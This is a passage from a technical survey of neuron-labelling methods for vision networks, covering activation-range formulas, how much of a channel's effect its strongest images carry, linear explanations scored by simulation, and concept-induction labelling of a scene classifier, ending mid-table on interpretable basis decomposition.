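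Other units match unrelated concepts in different activation ranges. One matched "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park". La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and found that only about 15% had related labels in every range. They classed the other 85% or so as polysemantic, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found for the strongest activations. They warn that the judgement is subjective and that the numbers are only an indication.

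The two percentages also come from different tests. Over the full range, a unit passes only if the labels in all five ranges are related, so it has more chances to fail. If each range had an independent 31% chance of containing something unrelated, about 84% of units would fail at least once. The rise to 85% therefore does not show that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) presents NeuronLens, a method that starts with a concept and looks for the matching range of activations. It calculates the mean and standard deviation of a unit's activations on all examples of the concept. The concept's range extends τ standard deviations on either side of the mean, where the researcher chooses τ. If a unit's activations on roads average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the range is 4 to 6 when τ is 1 and 3 to 7 when τ is 2. The wider range includes more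 activations from roads but also more from other things, so τ works much like a match threshold.

### Whether the search finds the best formula

Beam search may cause some poor matches by discarding a short formula that would have led to the best long one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a search that always finds the formula with the highest IoU among those up to a fixed length. For each partial formula, the search calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that longer versions could reach. It drops any partial formula whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit found so far.

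On the top 0.5% of activations, beam search returned a different formula from the optimal one for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in an AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. But the optimal formulas were only slightly better, raising the mean IoU of the affected ResNet units from 0.073 to 0.077. Poor searching therefore explains little of the mismatch between formulas and activations. The optimal search took about 1.6 hours per ResNet unit, compared with about two minutes for a beam search that used some of the same estimates.

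Two formulas can also have the same IoU but suggest different things about a unit. For one unit, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which seems to mean that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room, so nothing supports that reading. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which describes the same pixels without the untested claim.

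La Rosa and Gilpin note that without a limit on formula length, their estimate of the highest reachable IoU would approach 1. An IoU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the formula was allowed to be.

### Formulas without human-labelled pictures

All these methods need pictures in which someone has labelled every region. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) instead uses a segmentation model, which divides a picture into regions and labels them from any list of words the researcher supplies. The rest of the method stays the same, with five ranges and formulas of up to three concepts.

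On a ResNet-18 scene classifier, the model's labels gave results close to those from human labels. Activation coverage in the strongest range was 0.21 with the model's labels and 0.18 with human ones. In the weakest range it was 0.33 and 0.35, well below the 0.54 in the 2023 study. The default labels were now "person" and "building" instead of colours. These objects cover less of a typical picture, which may explain the drop.

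Although the two sets of labels had similar scores, the concepts they led to were 86% the same in the weakest range but only 56% the same in the strongest. Some of the differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for what was probably the same kind of object. Others arose because the unit responded to a visual pattern that was not on the list, so each search returned a different substitute.

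La Rosa and Gilpin also tested a bird classifier on photographs from Caltech-UCSD Birds, the collection used in the bird study. They gave five segmentation models the same list of words. In the weakest range, activation coverage varied from 0.44 to 0.93 depending on the segmentation model. In the strongest range, it varied only from 0.15 to 0.19.

The highest coverage in the strongest range, 0.67, came from an older kind of segmentation model with a fixed list of everyday objects. Its formulas used words such as "bird" and "animal", which cover most of what a bird classifier responds to but do not help distinguish 200 species. Its detection accuracy was only 0.03. The main open-vocabulary model, which could use species and colours, had a lower coverage of 0.19 but a higher detection accuracy of 0.13.

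In a survey, 100 people rated explanations from 1 to 5 on how many of the concepts appeared in the highlighted regions and how many were relevant to the task. For the bird classifier, explanations from the fixed list scored higher on how many concepts appeared in the regions (3.83 versus 3.32), but the open-vocabulary explanations scored much higher on relevance (4.30 versus 2.59).

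## How much of a neuron's effect its strongest activations carry

Most of the methods described so far name a unit from the pictures that activate it most. That works well only if those pictures account for much of the unit's effect on the network's predictions. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) tested this in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* by switching off the channels of a ResNet-50 one at a time. On average, the 100 pictures that activated a channel most accounted for only 1.5% of its effect.

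### Measuring the effect of one channel

For each channel, Oikarinen and Weng set the activation to zero and ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures through the network. They recorded whether each answer changed and how much the loss changed. (The loss is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability.) The *impact* of a channel on one picture combines the two:

impact = (change in accuracy − change in loss) / 2

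change in accuracy = (correct with the channel − correct without it) / (number of pictures the full network gets right)

change in loss = (loss with the channel − loss without it) / (total loss of the full network)

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A positive impact means that the channel helps with that picture.

Suppose a network gets 800 of 1,000 pictures right and has a total loss of 1,000. On one picture, removing a channel turns a right answer into a wrong one and raises the loss from 0.5 to 1.5. The change in accuracy is 1/800 and the change in loss is −1/1,000, so the impact is about 0.0011. On another picture, removing the channel leaves the answer the same and lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4, so the impact is −0.00005. A single changed answer can therefore outweigh many small changes in loss.

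The researchers then ranked the pictures by how strongly they activate the channel, averaged over all places in the picture. *Top impact* is the share of the channel's total impact that comes from the highest-ranked pictures, ignoring plus and minus signs:

top impact(β) = (sum of |impact| over the strongest fraction β of pictures) / (sum of |impact| over all pictures)

If every picture mattered equally, top impact would equal β, so the strongest 10% of pictures would carry 10% of the impact. The table compares this baseline with the averages for ResNet-50, from its first convolution to layer 4, the last group of layers before the class scores.

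| Strongest pictures | If all mattered equally | First convolution | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 14.8% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
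| 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 59.5% | 62.1% | 76.9% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

MILAN uses the 15 pictures that activate a neuron most strongly, and CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100. Each of the top 15 has almost nine times the impact of an average picture, but together they carry very little of the total because there are 50,000 pictures. The pictures ranked between 5,000 and 25,000 carry 46% of the impact, more than the top 5,000 do.

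In the first convolution, the pictures that activate a channel most strongly contribute hardly more to its effect than the rest, probably because nearly every photograph contains some of the edge or colour the channel responds to. Layer 4 channels are more selective, and the 10% of pictures that activate them most strongly account for almost 40% of their effect. The overall average is closer to those of the later layers because they have more channels.

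### What a name from the top pictures covers

Suppose a name fits the 100 pictures that activate a channel most strongly and no others. Raters who check the name only against those pictures will give it a perfect score, even though they account for only about 1.5% of the channel's impact. A good name will usually cover more than this, because a name like "dog" also fits pictures of dogs further down the ranking. But raters would have to check the lower-ranked pictures to find out how much more.

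The result applies less directly to Network Dissection, which uses the strongest 0.5% of places rather than of pictures. With a 7 × 7 grid, those places could be spread over up to a quarter of the pictures. The pictures it masks may therefore carry a good deal of the impact, but the masks still leave out the weaker activations in those pictures.

### Why the top pictures may matter more than the table suggests

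Removing a channel changes the loss little when the network is confident. If the correct class leads by 8 points in a choice between two classes, and removing a channel cuts the lead to 7, the loss rises by only about 0.0006. When the network is uncertain about a picture, cutting the lead from 0.2 to 0 raises the loss by 0.095, more than 150 times as much. A channel's strongest pictures are often clear examples of a class, so this measure may undervalue them. Oikarinen and Weng adjusted the network's confidence before calculating the loss, which probably reduces the problem without removing it.

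Setting a channel to zero also removes any constant background level. If a channel's activation is about 0.4 on every picture, zeroing it changes all the class scores, even though a constant carries no information about what is in the picture. Replacing the activation with its average would avoid this, and the researchers do so in a different test, described below.

Adding up absolute values also means that many tiny changes in the loss count as effects that need explaining, even when they cancel out. Suppose a channel lowers the loss by 1.0 on each of 20 strong pictures, raises it by 0.02 on each of 490 others, and lowers it by 0.02 on each of another 490. The 20 pictures account for the whole net benefit, but they make up only 20 of the 39.6 total in absolute values, or 51%. Absolute values are still a reasonable choice, because signed values would be worse for channels whose helpful and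 harmful effects nearly cancel.

Finally, removing one channel at a time can hide effects that it shares with other units, because those units can often perform much of the same function, as the earlier removal tests suggested.

All this suggests the table understates the importance of the strongest pictures, perhaps by a lot. But even if the true share of the top 100 were ten times as high, it would be only 15%.

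### Predicting the whole range of activations

Oikarinen and Weng's alternative is a *linear explanation*, which predicts a unit's activation as a weighted sum of the probabilities that certain concepts are in the picture:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(concept 1) + w₂ × P(concept 2) + … + constant

For one channel, the result was 2.45 × "decapod crustacean" + 1.30 × "wind instrument" + 0.47. The predicted activation is 2.92 for a picture that certainly shows a lobster, 1.77 for one with a flute and 0.47 for one with neither. CLIP-Dissect named this channel "lobster". Network Dissection named it "hand" and MILAN named it "human hands", perhaps because people in photographs often hold lobsters and flutes.

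The fitting procedure has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability that each concept is in each picture. One version uses the dataset's own labels. The other uses SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, with two constants adjusted so that its probabilities match known ImageNet labels. Its list has 8,438 class names, Broden labels and common nouns.
2. On 70% of the pictures, find the weights that best predict the unit's activation. The calculation minimises the squared error plus a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
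3. Build a short list from the concepts with the highest weights. At each round, try ten candidates and add the one that improves the prediction most. Stop at ten concepts, or when the correlation with the real activations, checked on another 10% of the pictures, would rise by less than 0.02.
4. Recalculate the weights of the chosen concepts without the penalty, and test the result on the remaining 20% of the pictures.

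In layer 4 of ResNet-50, the SigLIP version used 4.7 concepts per channel on average, while the formulas for activation ranges in the previous section can need 15 concepts in total. A linear explanation expresses strength through its weights, so one short formula can describe both strong and moderate activations.

Channel 136 in layer 4 activates most strongly for snow and skiing, and its explanation includes "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled". At lower activations, many of the pictures show dogs and similar animals. The older methods found only the snow. Sled dogs may connect the two, but a person who had only the name "snow" would not expect the channel to respond to dogs. Channel 140, by contrast, responds to birds at every activation level, though the kind of bird varies.

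### Scoring an explanation by simulation

An accurate explanation should be enough to predict a neuron's activation on a new picture. Oikarinen and Weng test this with *simulation*, a method they adapted from research on language models. A second SigLIP model estimates the probability that each named concept appears in each of 10,000 new pictures, and the formula turns those probabilities into predicted activations. The *correlation score* compares the predictions with the real activations. A perfect match scores 1, and predictions unrelated to the activations score about 0.

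The *ablation score* tests whether the predictions can replace the real activations inside the network:

ablation score = 1 − (sum of |loss with predicted activations − original loss|) / (sum of |loss with the average activation − original loss|)

A score of 1 means the replacement leaves every picture's loss unchanged, and 0 means it does no better than giving the channel its average activation on every picture.

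| Explanation | Correlation | Correlation with a CLIP simulator | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.022 |
| Linear, from labels | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.043 |
| Linear, from SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.073 |

These are averages over layer 4 of ResNet-50. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that the best straight-line prediction explains, so 0.38 corresponds to roughly 14% and MILAN's 0.09 to less than 1%. The ablation scores are even less encouraging, as the best method removes only about 7% of the disturbance that a constant average would cause.

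Linear explanations score higher partly because they use several concepts. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) limited them to one concept per channel, the SigLIP version still had the highest correlation, 0.24 compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect. Choosing a concept to fit the whole activation range therefore helps, but most of the further rise to 0.38 comes from the extra concepts. The five-range formulas scored only 0.15 even with 15 concepts, possibly because their labelled pictures lack many of the animal species that matter to an ImageNet classifier.

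The naming model also affects the scores. The explainer and the simulator are different SigLIP models, but they may share mistakes. With a CLIP simulator, the SigLIP explanations' correlation fell by about a fifth, but they still ranked first. Explanations from labels can score lower because they sometimes use terms that a simulator may not recognize, such as "leporid" (a rabbit or hare).

A low score can therefore come from a bad explanation, a bad simulator or a unit with no simple meaning. Oikarinen and Weng think the units are a large part of the problem. Their scores do not separate the three causes, so the 14% is not an upper limit on what concept names could explain.

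### People and weaker activations

People also find it harder to predict a unit's behaviour away from its strongest activations. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this on 767 units in nine image models. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then judged which of two new pictures activates it more.

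When the two new pictures came from the extremes, participants were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then repeated the test on two models, using less extreme pictures from the 99th down to the 85th percentile of each unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling at lower ones. With computer-generated examples in place of the photographs, accuracy was already close to guessing at the 99th percentile. Units that were easy at the extremes did not reliably stay easy with less extreme pictures.

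The 99th percentile is still a high activation. It corresponds to rank 500 among 50,000 pictures, and in the impact table, the top 1,000 account for only about a tenth of a ResNet-50 channel's effect.

Part of the drop may come from the design of the test. The example pictures always came from the extremes, so participants never saw examples of middling activation. The two new pictures also differed less in activation, which makes the choice harder even for someone who understands the unit. Zimmermann and colleagues defend the test by noting that each unit's activations form a single smooth distribution, with no separate peak for the strongest pictures. That makes a sudden change of meaning less likely, but a unit with a smooth distribution can still respond most strongly to snow and less strongly to dogs.

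Even the 80% is inflated. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the ranking, which reveal little about what a unit responds to. Participants should have had to guess, but for ResNet-50 they were right 60% of the time, probably by ruling out the picture that resembled the weakest examples. The original study's 83% for ResNet-50 is therefore 23 points above the score people get with almost no information about the pictures that activate the unit most strongly.

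### Testing names on all pictures

Checking a name only against the pictures that activate a unit most strongly has a further flaw. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate it in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* with a unit that responds to pets. Of six pictures, the unit is active on the two dogs and the cat but not on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo.

| Name | Share of active pictures that the name fits | Share of pictures fitting the name that are active | IoU |
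|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| "Cat" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "Pet" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Animal" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second and third columns are *recall* and *precision*, the standard names for the previous section's explanation coverage and sample coverage. The usual check with human raters measures only recall, so "animal" passes as easily as "pet". A check that measured only precision would accept "dog" and "cat".

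Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests for scoring methods. They took a correct name for a unit and either deleted half of its labels at random or added random labels until there were twice as many. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 measures passed, including correlation and IoU. Recall never fell when they added random labels. But correlation failed when half the pictures came from the unit's strongest activations and half were chosen at random, which is a common way to save money.

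They also found that scores based on generated pictures of a concept favour names that are too narrow. This may explain the mixed results for LINE, the method that asks a language model for new names. Zaigrajew and colleagues report that on a ResNet-18 scene classifier, LINE scored higher than Describe-and-Dissect, another method based on language models, on generated pictures (0.93 to 0.85) but lower in correlation across real pictures (0.051 to 0.064).

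Newer methods still often begin with strong activations. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) groups the pictures that activate a neuron above a threshold before naming them. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a simulation score for visual neurons of 0.160 when explanations are based on strong examples and 0.140 when they are based on random ones. But the test pictures also came from each neuron's top 20, so the comparison favours the strong examples and doesn't test the rest of the activation range.

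*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives its explainer, a language model, examples at several activation strengths, so the explainer can take moderate activations into account. In one prompt, a blue and white sky and a green leaf each have an activation of 6 out of 10, and a bird's feathers have 3. But the same model is also the simulator in this example, so the explainer and simulator share any misunderstanding of a word.

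*Beyond Top Activations* replaces the simulator with people. Labelling all 50,000 pictures for one name would cost about $600, so the researchers chose 180 per unit. They favoured pictures likely to affect the correlation and corrected for that choice when calculating it. Three online workers judged whether each picture contained the concept. The study covered 100 units in each of two networks and compared five methods, each limited to one concept or description per unit.

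| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, from SigLIP | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.117 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.126 |

INVERT takes its names from dataset labels. MAIA is a language-model agent that can generate and edit pictures to test its hypotheses, but it did worse than CLIP-Dissect's simple word matching. The researchers suggest that methods based on language models produce overly specific descriptions because they focus on the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly.

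These scores combine the workers' answers with SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept is present, which could favour explanations that SigLIP produced. With a prior that treats every picture alike, the linear explanations scored only 0.126 and 0.102. They still came first, but their lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant. Worker error makes such small differences hard to measure. In a check on ten units, the workers were wrong about 23% of the time, compared with the 13% that Oikarinen and colleagues estimated from five units in the 2025 version of the study.

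## Labelling the neurons of a scene classifier from a Wikipedia concept hierarchy

Another way to test a neuron's label is to collect new photographs of the labelled concept and check whether the neuron fires for them. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) brings together several years of this work, led from Kansas State University, on a classifier of scenes such as kitchens and highways. A logical reasoner proposed the labels. Of the 64 neurons in the layer studied, 14 never fired and 20 got a label that passed the test. Most of those 20 also fired for more than half of the photographs collected for other labels.

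### From activations to a label

The researchers trained the classifier, a ResNet50V2, on ten kinds of scene from ADE20K, a collection of more than 27,000 photographs in which people have labelled the objects. It classified 86% of its validation photographs correctly. The 64 neurons are in its last hidden layer. Each produces one number for a whole photograph rather than an activation map, so its label describes what is in the photograph but not where it is.

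The procedure for one neuron has four steps:

1. Run 1,370 photographs through the network and find the neuron's highest activation.
2. Put the photographs that reach at least 80% of that maximum in a positive set and those at or below 20% in a negative set. Leave out the rest.
3. Link the objects in each photograph to classes of the same name in a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia.
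4. Search for a class, or a combination of classes, that fits the positive photographs and not the negative ones.

The last step is called *concept induction*. The program uses the hierarchy to infer one class from another. For example, if the hierarchy lists skyscrapers as a kind of building, a photograph with a skyscraper also counts as containing a building. Often no expression separates the two sets perfectly, so the program ranks those that come closest.

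*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) uses neuron 1, whose maximum activation is 10.90, as its running example. The neuron's positive photographs have activations of at least 8.72, and its negative ones at most 2.18. Its top-ranked label was "crosswalk". Some labels combine two objects, such as "shower stall" and "cistern", and fit only photographs that contain both.

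Of the two million classes, the program can use only those it can link to an object labelled in the photographs. If a neuron responds to a colour or a texture, the program would name it after whatever objects tend to appear with that colour or texture.

### A different meaning of "coverage"

The program ranks labels by a score that the researchers call coverage:

coverage score = (positive photographs that fit the label + negative photographs that do not) / (all photographs in both sets)

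This measures how well a label sorts the chosen photographs, not the share of activations that have names. It excludes every photograph between the 20% and 80% cut-offs.

A useless label can also get a high score. With 20 positive and 980 negative photographs, a label that fits none of them scores 0.98. The top label for each of the 50 active neurons scored at least 0.96. The label combining "paper towels" and "jar" scored 0.999 for neuron 60, but none of the 87 new photographs used to test it activated the neuron.

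### How many labels passed

To test a label, the researchers searched Google Images for it and ran 80% of the results through the network. They called the label *confirmed* if at least 80% of these *target* photographs activated the neuron. For "crosswalk", 165 of 186 did (89%). Twenty neurons had a confirmed label, which is 31% of the layer, or 40% of the neurons that ever fired. These neurons had 19 different labels, because two were labelled "skyscraper".

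The 2023 paper describes a much stricter test, in which a neuron counts as activated only above 80% of its maximum, but the published numbers do not fit that description. They would require activations above that threshold, 8.72, on 43 of the 47 held-out crosswalk photographs, but the median activation was 4.13. Later tables give the same percentages for activations above zero. The 20 labels therefore seem to have passed a test that counted any activation above zero, and "crosswalk" would have failed at 80% of the maximum.

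The researchers used the remaining 20% of the photographs for a Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the activations and checks whether those for target photographs tend to rank higher. Nineteen of the 20 neurons passed. The exception was the neuron labelled "building", which fired for 81% of the building photographs and 73% of the others.

A lower-ranked label sometimes passed when the first failed. For neuron 62, the program ranked "sideboard" first, but only 21% of the target photographs for that label activated the neuron, compared with 84% for its third-ranked label, "buffet". A buffet can be the same piece of furniture, though a web search for the word probably also finds tables of food. Counting the top three labels instead of only the first raises the number of neurons with a confirmed label from 20 to 23.

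### CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4 on the same layer

Dalal and colleagues also labelled the same neurons using CLIP-Dissect and the language model GPT-4. The CLIP-Dissect labels came from its list of 20,000 common words. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the names of the objects in the positive photographs and in one negative photograph per scene class, and GPT-4 suggested what set the positive photographs apart.

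| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label | Different labels | Confirmed neurons that pass the statistical test | Confirmed neurons active on under half of the other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept induction | 20 | 19 | 19 | 7 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 14 | 25 | 15 |

The last column follows from the published rates for each neuron. The CLIP-Dissect results list only 48 of the 50 active neurons, so its total could be slightly low. GPT-4's total may be 26 rather than 25, because one neuron's printed p-value of 0.164 does not match its test score of −2.4, which corresponds to 0.0164.

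*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) concludes that concept induction did best, partly because it produced more different labels. The paper counts 19 different labels that passed the statistical test for concept induction and 12 for GPT-4. Its tables support a smaller advantage, 18 to 14, because "skyscraper" appears twice and both of GPT-4's failed labels passed on other neurons. GPT-4's labels do overlap, however, with "Bathroom" and "Bathroom Interior" counted separately.

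GPT-4 did better by number of neurons, and its labels were less often attached to neurons that fire for nearly everything. Many of its labels just name a scene, such as "Kitchen" or "Bedroom". Such labels may suit neurons just before the class scores, but they add little to an explanation of why the network classified an image as a kitchen.

In a separate study, people compared lists of concepts describing the difference between two sets of photographs. Here too they preferred GPT-4, choosing its list over the one from concept induction 63% of the time. They chose lists written by people over GPT-4's 69% of the time and over concept induction's 83% of the time.

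The three methods often succeeded on different neurons. For neuron 6, concept induction proposed "dishcloth" and "toaster", but only 16% of the target photographs activated the neuron. GPT-4 proposed "Kitchen", and 87% of the target photographs for that label activated it. At least one method produced a confirmed label for 33 of the 50 active neurons, so a good part of what any single method leaves unnamed is due to the words it chose.

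### Separating the photographs at other cut-offs

The choice of 80% and 20% for the positive and negative sets was a guess, and the group had tried other rules first. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, compared three on 29 neurons, and the later 2023 paper added a fourth and more neurons:

| Positive photographs | Negative photographs |
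|---|---|
| At least 50% of the maximum | Below 50% |
| At least 50% of the maximum | Exactly zero |
| Anything above zero | Exactly zero |
| At least 80% of the maximum | Below 80% |

The choice of rule hardly changed the results. The same 19 neurons would have had confirmed labels under all four rules. The rates for most of the other neurons changed by a few percentage points, though the rate for neuron 55 fell from 54% under the first rule to 34% under the fourth.

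This is weak evidence that the cut-offs don't matter. Each "label" in these trials was a list of all the words in the program's top 50 answers. Eleven words, including "ceiling", "chair" and "floor", appeared on all three original lists for neuron 5. Lists of such common words would barely change whichever photographs went into the two sets. According to the later paper, the network in these trials was also incompletely trained and classified poorly. The trials didn't include the 80% and 20% rule that the group eventually adopted.

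### Why a confirmed label can be wrong most of the time

The 2024 paper tests a label only on photographs of the concept, and accepts it "regardless of how much or how often" the neuron fires for anything else. A neuron that fires for everything would pass with any label. Neuron 43 comes close, firing for 96% of the photographs of central reservations (the strips that divide a road) and 85% of the photographs collected for other labels. The label "mountain" also passed for this neuron, which fired for 99% of the mountain photographs.

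Even a fairly selective neuron can fire mostly for other things if its concept is rare. If 50 of 1,000 photographs showed a crosswalk, neuron 1 would fire for about 44 of them and for about 268 (28%) of the others. Only 14% of the photographs that activate the neuron would then show a crosswalk.

Some of these apparent errors are correct, because photographs collected for "edifice" and "skyscraper" count as non-target for a neuron labelled "skyscraper", although they probably show skyscrapers. But objects that appear in both target and non-target photographs cannot explain most of the 85% for neuron 43.

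### Error margins and the cost of a higher cut-off

*Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measures how often each neuron fires for photographs that don't show the concept it is labelled with, counting only activations above a given share of the neuron's maximum. The paper calls this rate the label's *error margin*. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler measured it first on Google photographs, then on 1,050 ADE20K photographs to which online workers had added missing labels.

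| Activations counted | "Buffet", Google | "Buffet", ADE20K | "Crosswalk", Google | "Crosswalk", ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 32.7% | 40.1% | 28.2% | 21.5% |
| Above 20% of maximum | 12.4% | 25.8% | 6.8% | 16.4% |
| Above 40% of maximum | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.5% | 9.8% |
| Above 60% of maximum | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

A strong activation is better evidence for a label than a weak one. The researchers state that when neuron 62 exceeds 20% of its maximum, the network has detected a buffet and is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases, but 12.4% is the share of photographs without a buffet that pass this cut-off. The chance that a detection is wrong also depends on how common buffets are. If 50 of 1,000 photographs show a buffet and all 50 pass, about 118 of the other 950 pass too, and about 70% of the detections are wrong.

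Raising the cut-off makes the name more reliable but leaves more of the neuron's activity without a name. The studies report target rates only for activations above zero, so this loss is hard to measure for most labels, but it can be estimated for neuron 1. A cut-off of 40% is an activation of 4.36, slightly above the median of 4.13 for crosswalk photographs, so at most half of them would pass. In the example with 1,000 photographs, that leaves up to 25 with a crosswalk and about 14 without. The name would be right up to nearly two thirds of the time instead of 14%, but every activation below 4.36 would be unexplained, including many that crosswalks caused.

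The margins hold less well on new photographs when the activation cut-off is high. Dalal and colleagues had predicted that the ADE20K rates would be no higher than the Google rates. This was true for 28 of the 33 concepts, both when counting any activation and when counting only activations above 20% of the maximum. It was true for 18 concepts above 40% and 15 above 60%. The 2024 paper reports a statistically significant overall decrease at every cut-off, but the 2026 version gives a p-value of 0.058 for the highest one, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

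### Reading several neurons together

Because a network can represent one concept across several neurons, the researchers also counted the photographs that activated several neurons with related labels at once.

| Neurons that must all fire | Skyscraper photographs that pass | Other photographs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99% | 55% |
| 22 and 54 | 97% | 47% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95% | 29% |
| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 81% | 13% |

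With all four neurons, errors fall by about three quarters and the group still fires for 81% of skyscraper photographs. Requiring each neuron to exceed 20% of its maximum cuts the errors to 0.9%. The 64 neurons can form about 2⁶⁴ groups, too many to test, so the researchers combined only neurons whose labels were related.

They also examined the whole layer at once by training a small classifier for each proposed concept on all 64 activations, to separate photographs with the concept from those without it. One version of the classifier uses a weighted sum of the activations, and another can draw a curved boundary. The weighted-sum classifiers were right 91.5% of the time on average for the 69 concepts from concept induction, 91.6% for CLIP-Dissect's 22 concepts and 87.6% for GPT-4's 21.

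The small classifier addresses the false positives because it can use some neurons as evidence against a concept that others weakly support. This test is also much easier to pass. Accuracy was at least 80% for 68 of the 69 concepts, including many whose labels had failed on their own neurons. A high score shows that the layer contains information correlated with the concept, which could be just the kind of room. For example, photographs of toilet brushes would be easy to pick out using a layer trained to recognise bathrooms. The test also does not measure how much of the layer's activity the 69 concepts together explain.

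### Other photographs and earlier layers

Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network, InceptionV3, and a different collection of scenes, SUN2012. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of those passed the statistical test. The earlier study had confirmed 20 neurons with 19 distinct labels, while this one confirmed 32 neurons with 24 distinct labels. They compare their 32 neurons with the earlier study's 19 labels, which mixes the two counts. In the new study, six neurons shared the label "snowy mountain", which was also one of the ten scenes the network had learned to recognise.

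False positives remained common. Each confirmed neuron fired for between 23% and 78% of non-target photographs. The rate was again lowest for a fairly specific object, the crosswalk, and it was highest for "fence".

Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, later applied the method to patches of farm photographs, replacing the object names with measurements of texture, edges and other visual properties. They examined four kinds of network at three depths. They tested 48,013 pairs of a neuron and a visual property on new images, and 27.4% passed. The average pass rate was 40.2% in the middle layers and 12.0% in the deep ones. These percentages are not shares of neurons with names, because one neuron can appear in many pairs.

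The researchers had previously ranked the sets of farm photographs by how well networks could classify them from patches that were mostly background. Stronger reliance on the background did not make the neurons easier to describe. The share of valid pairs was highest, at 40.5%, for sugarcane photographs with a moderate bias and lowest, at 19.2%, for cassava photographs with a strong bias.

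## How much of a prediction named concepts can account for

The small classifiers in the scene study showed that a layer contains information about many concepts, but not how much of a class score those concepts account for. Measuring that share requires describing both the class and the concepts as directions in the same layer. A *direction* is a list of weights, one for each unit. Multiplying each unit's activation by its weight and adding the results gives a single score. Because the score can draw on every unit, a direction can represent a concept that is spread over hundreds of them.

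Each class has a list of weights in its score formula. If researchers can write those weights as a sum of concept directions, the class score splits into one part for each concept. Whatever the concepts can't account for is called the *remainder*.

### Splitting a class score into concepts and a remainder

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, split class scores in this way for several scene classifiers. The method has three steps:

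1. For each of 660 objects and parts in Broden, the labelled collection behind Network Dissection, train a small classifier to detect the concept at each place in the last convolutional layer. The weights of this small classifier, centred and scaled to length 1, are the concept's direction.
2. Build up the weights of a scene class from these directions. At each round, add the concept that shrinks the remainder most, and readjust the amounts of the concepts already chosen. Only positive amounts are allowed, because "less airplane" is harder to understand than "more sofa".
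3. Multiply each piece by the activations of a particular picture to get its contribution to the score.

In symbols, w is the class's list of weights, q₁ to qₙ are the concept directions, s₁ to sₙ are their amounts and r is the remainder:

w = s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r

class score = s₁(q₁·a) + … + sₙ(qₙ·a) + r·a + constant

Here a is the pooled activation vector, and the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

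Suppose a layer has three units and the weights for "living room" are (7, 1, 2). The direction for "sofa" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the one for "table" is (0.8, −0.6, 0). Five times each direction adds up to (7, 1, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 2). For three pictures, leaving out the constant, the scores split as follows:

| Activations | "Sofa" | "Table" | Remainder | Class score | Remainder's share |
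|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | 10 | 5 | 6 | 21 | 29% |
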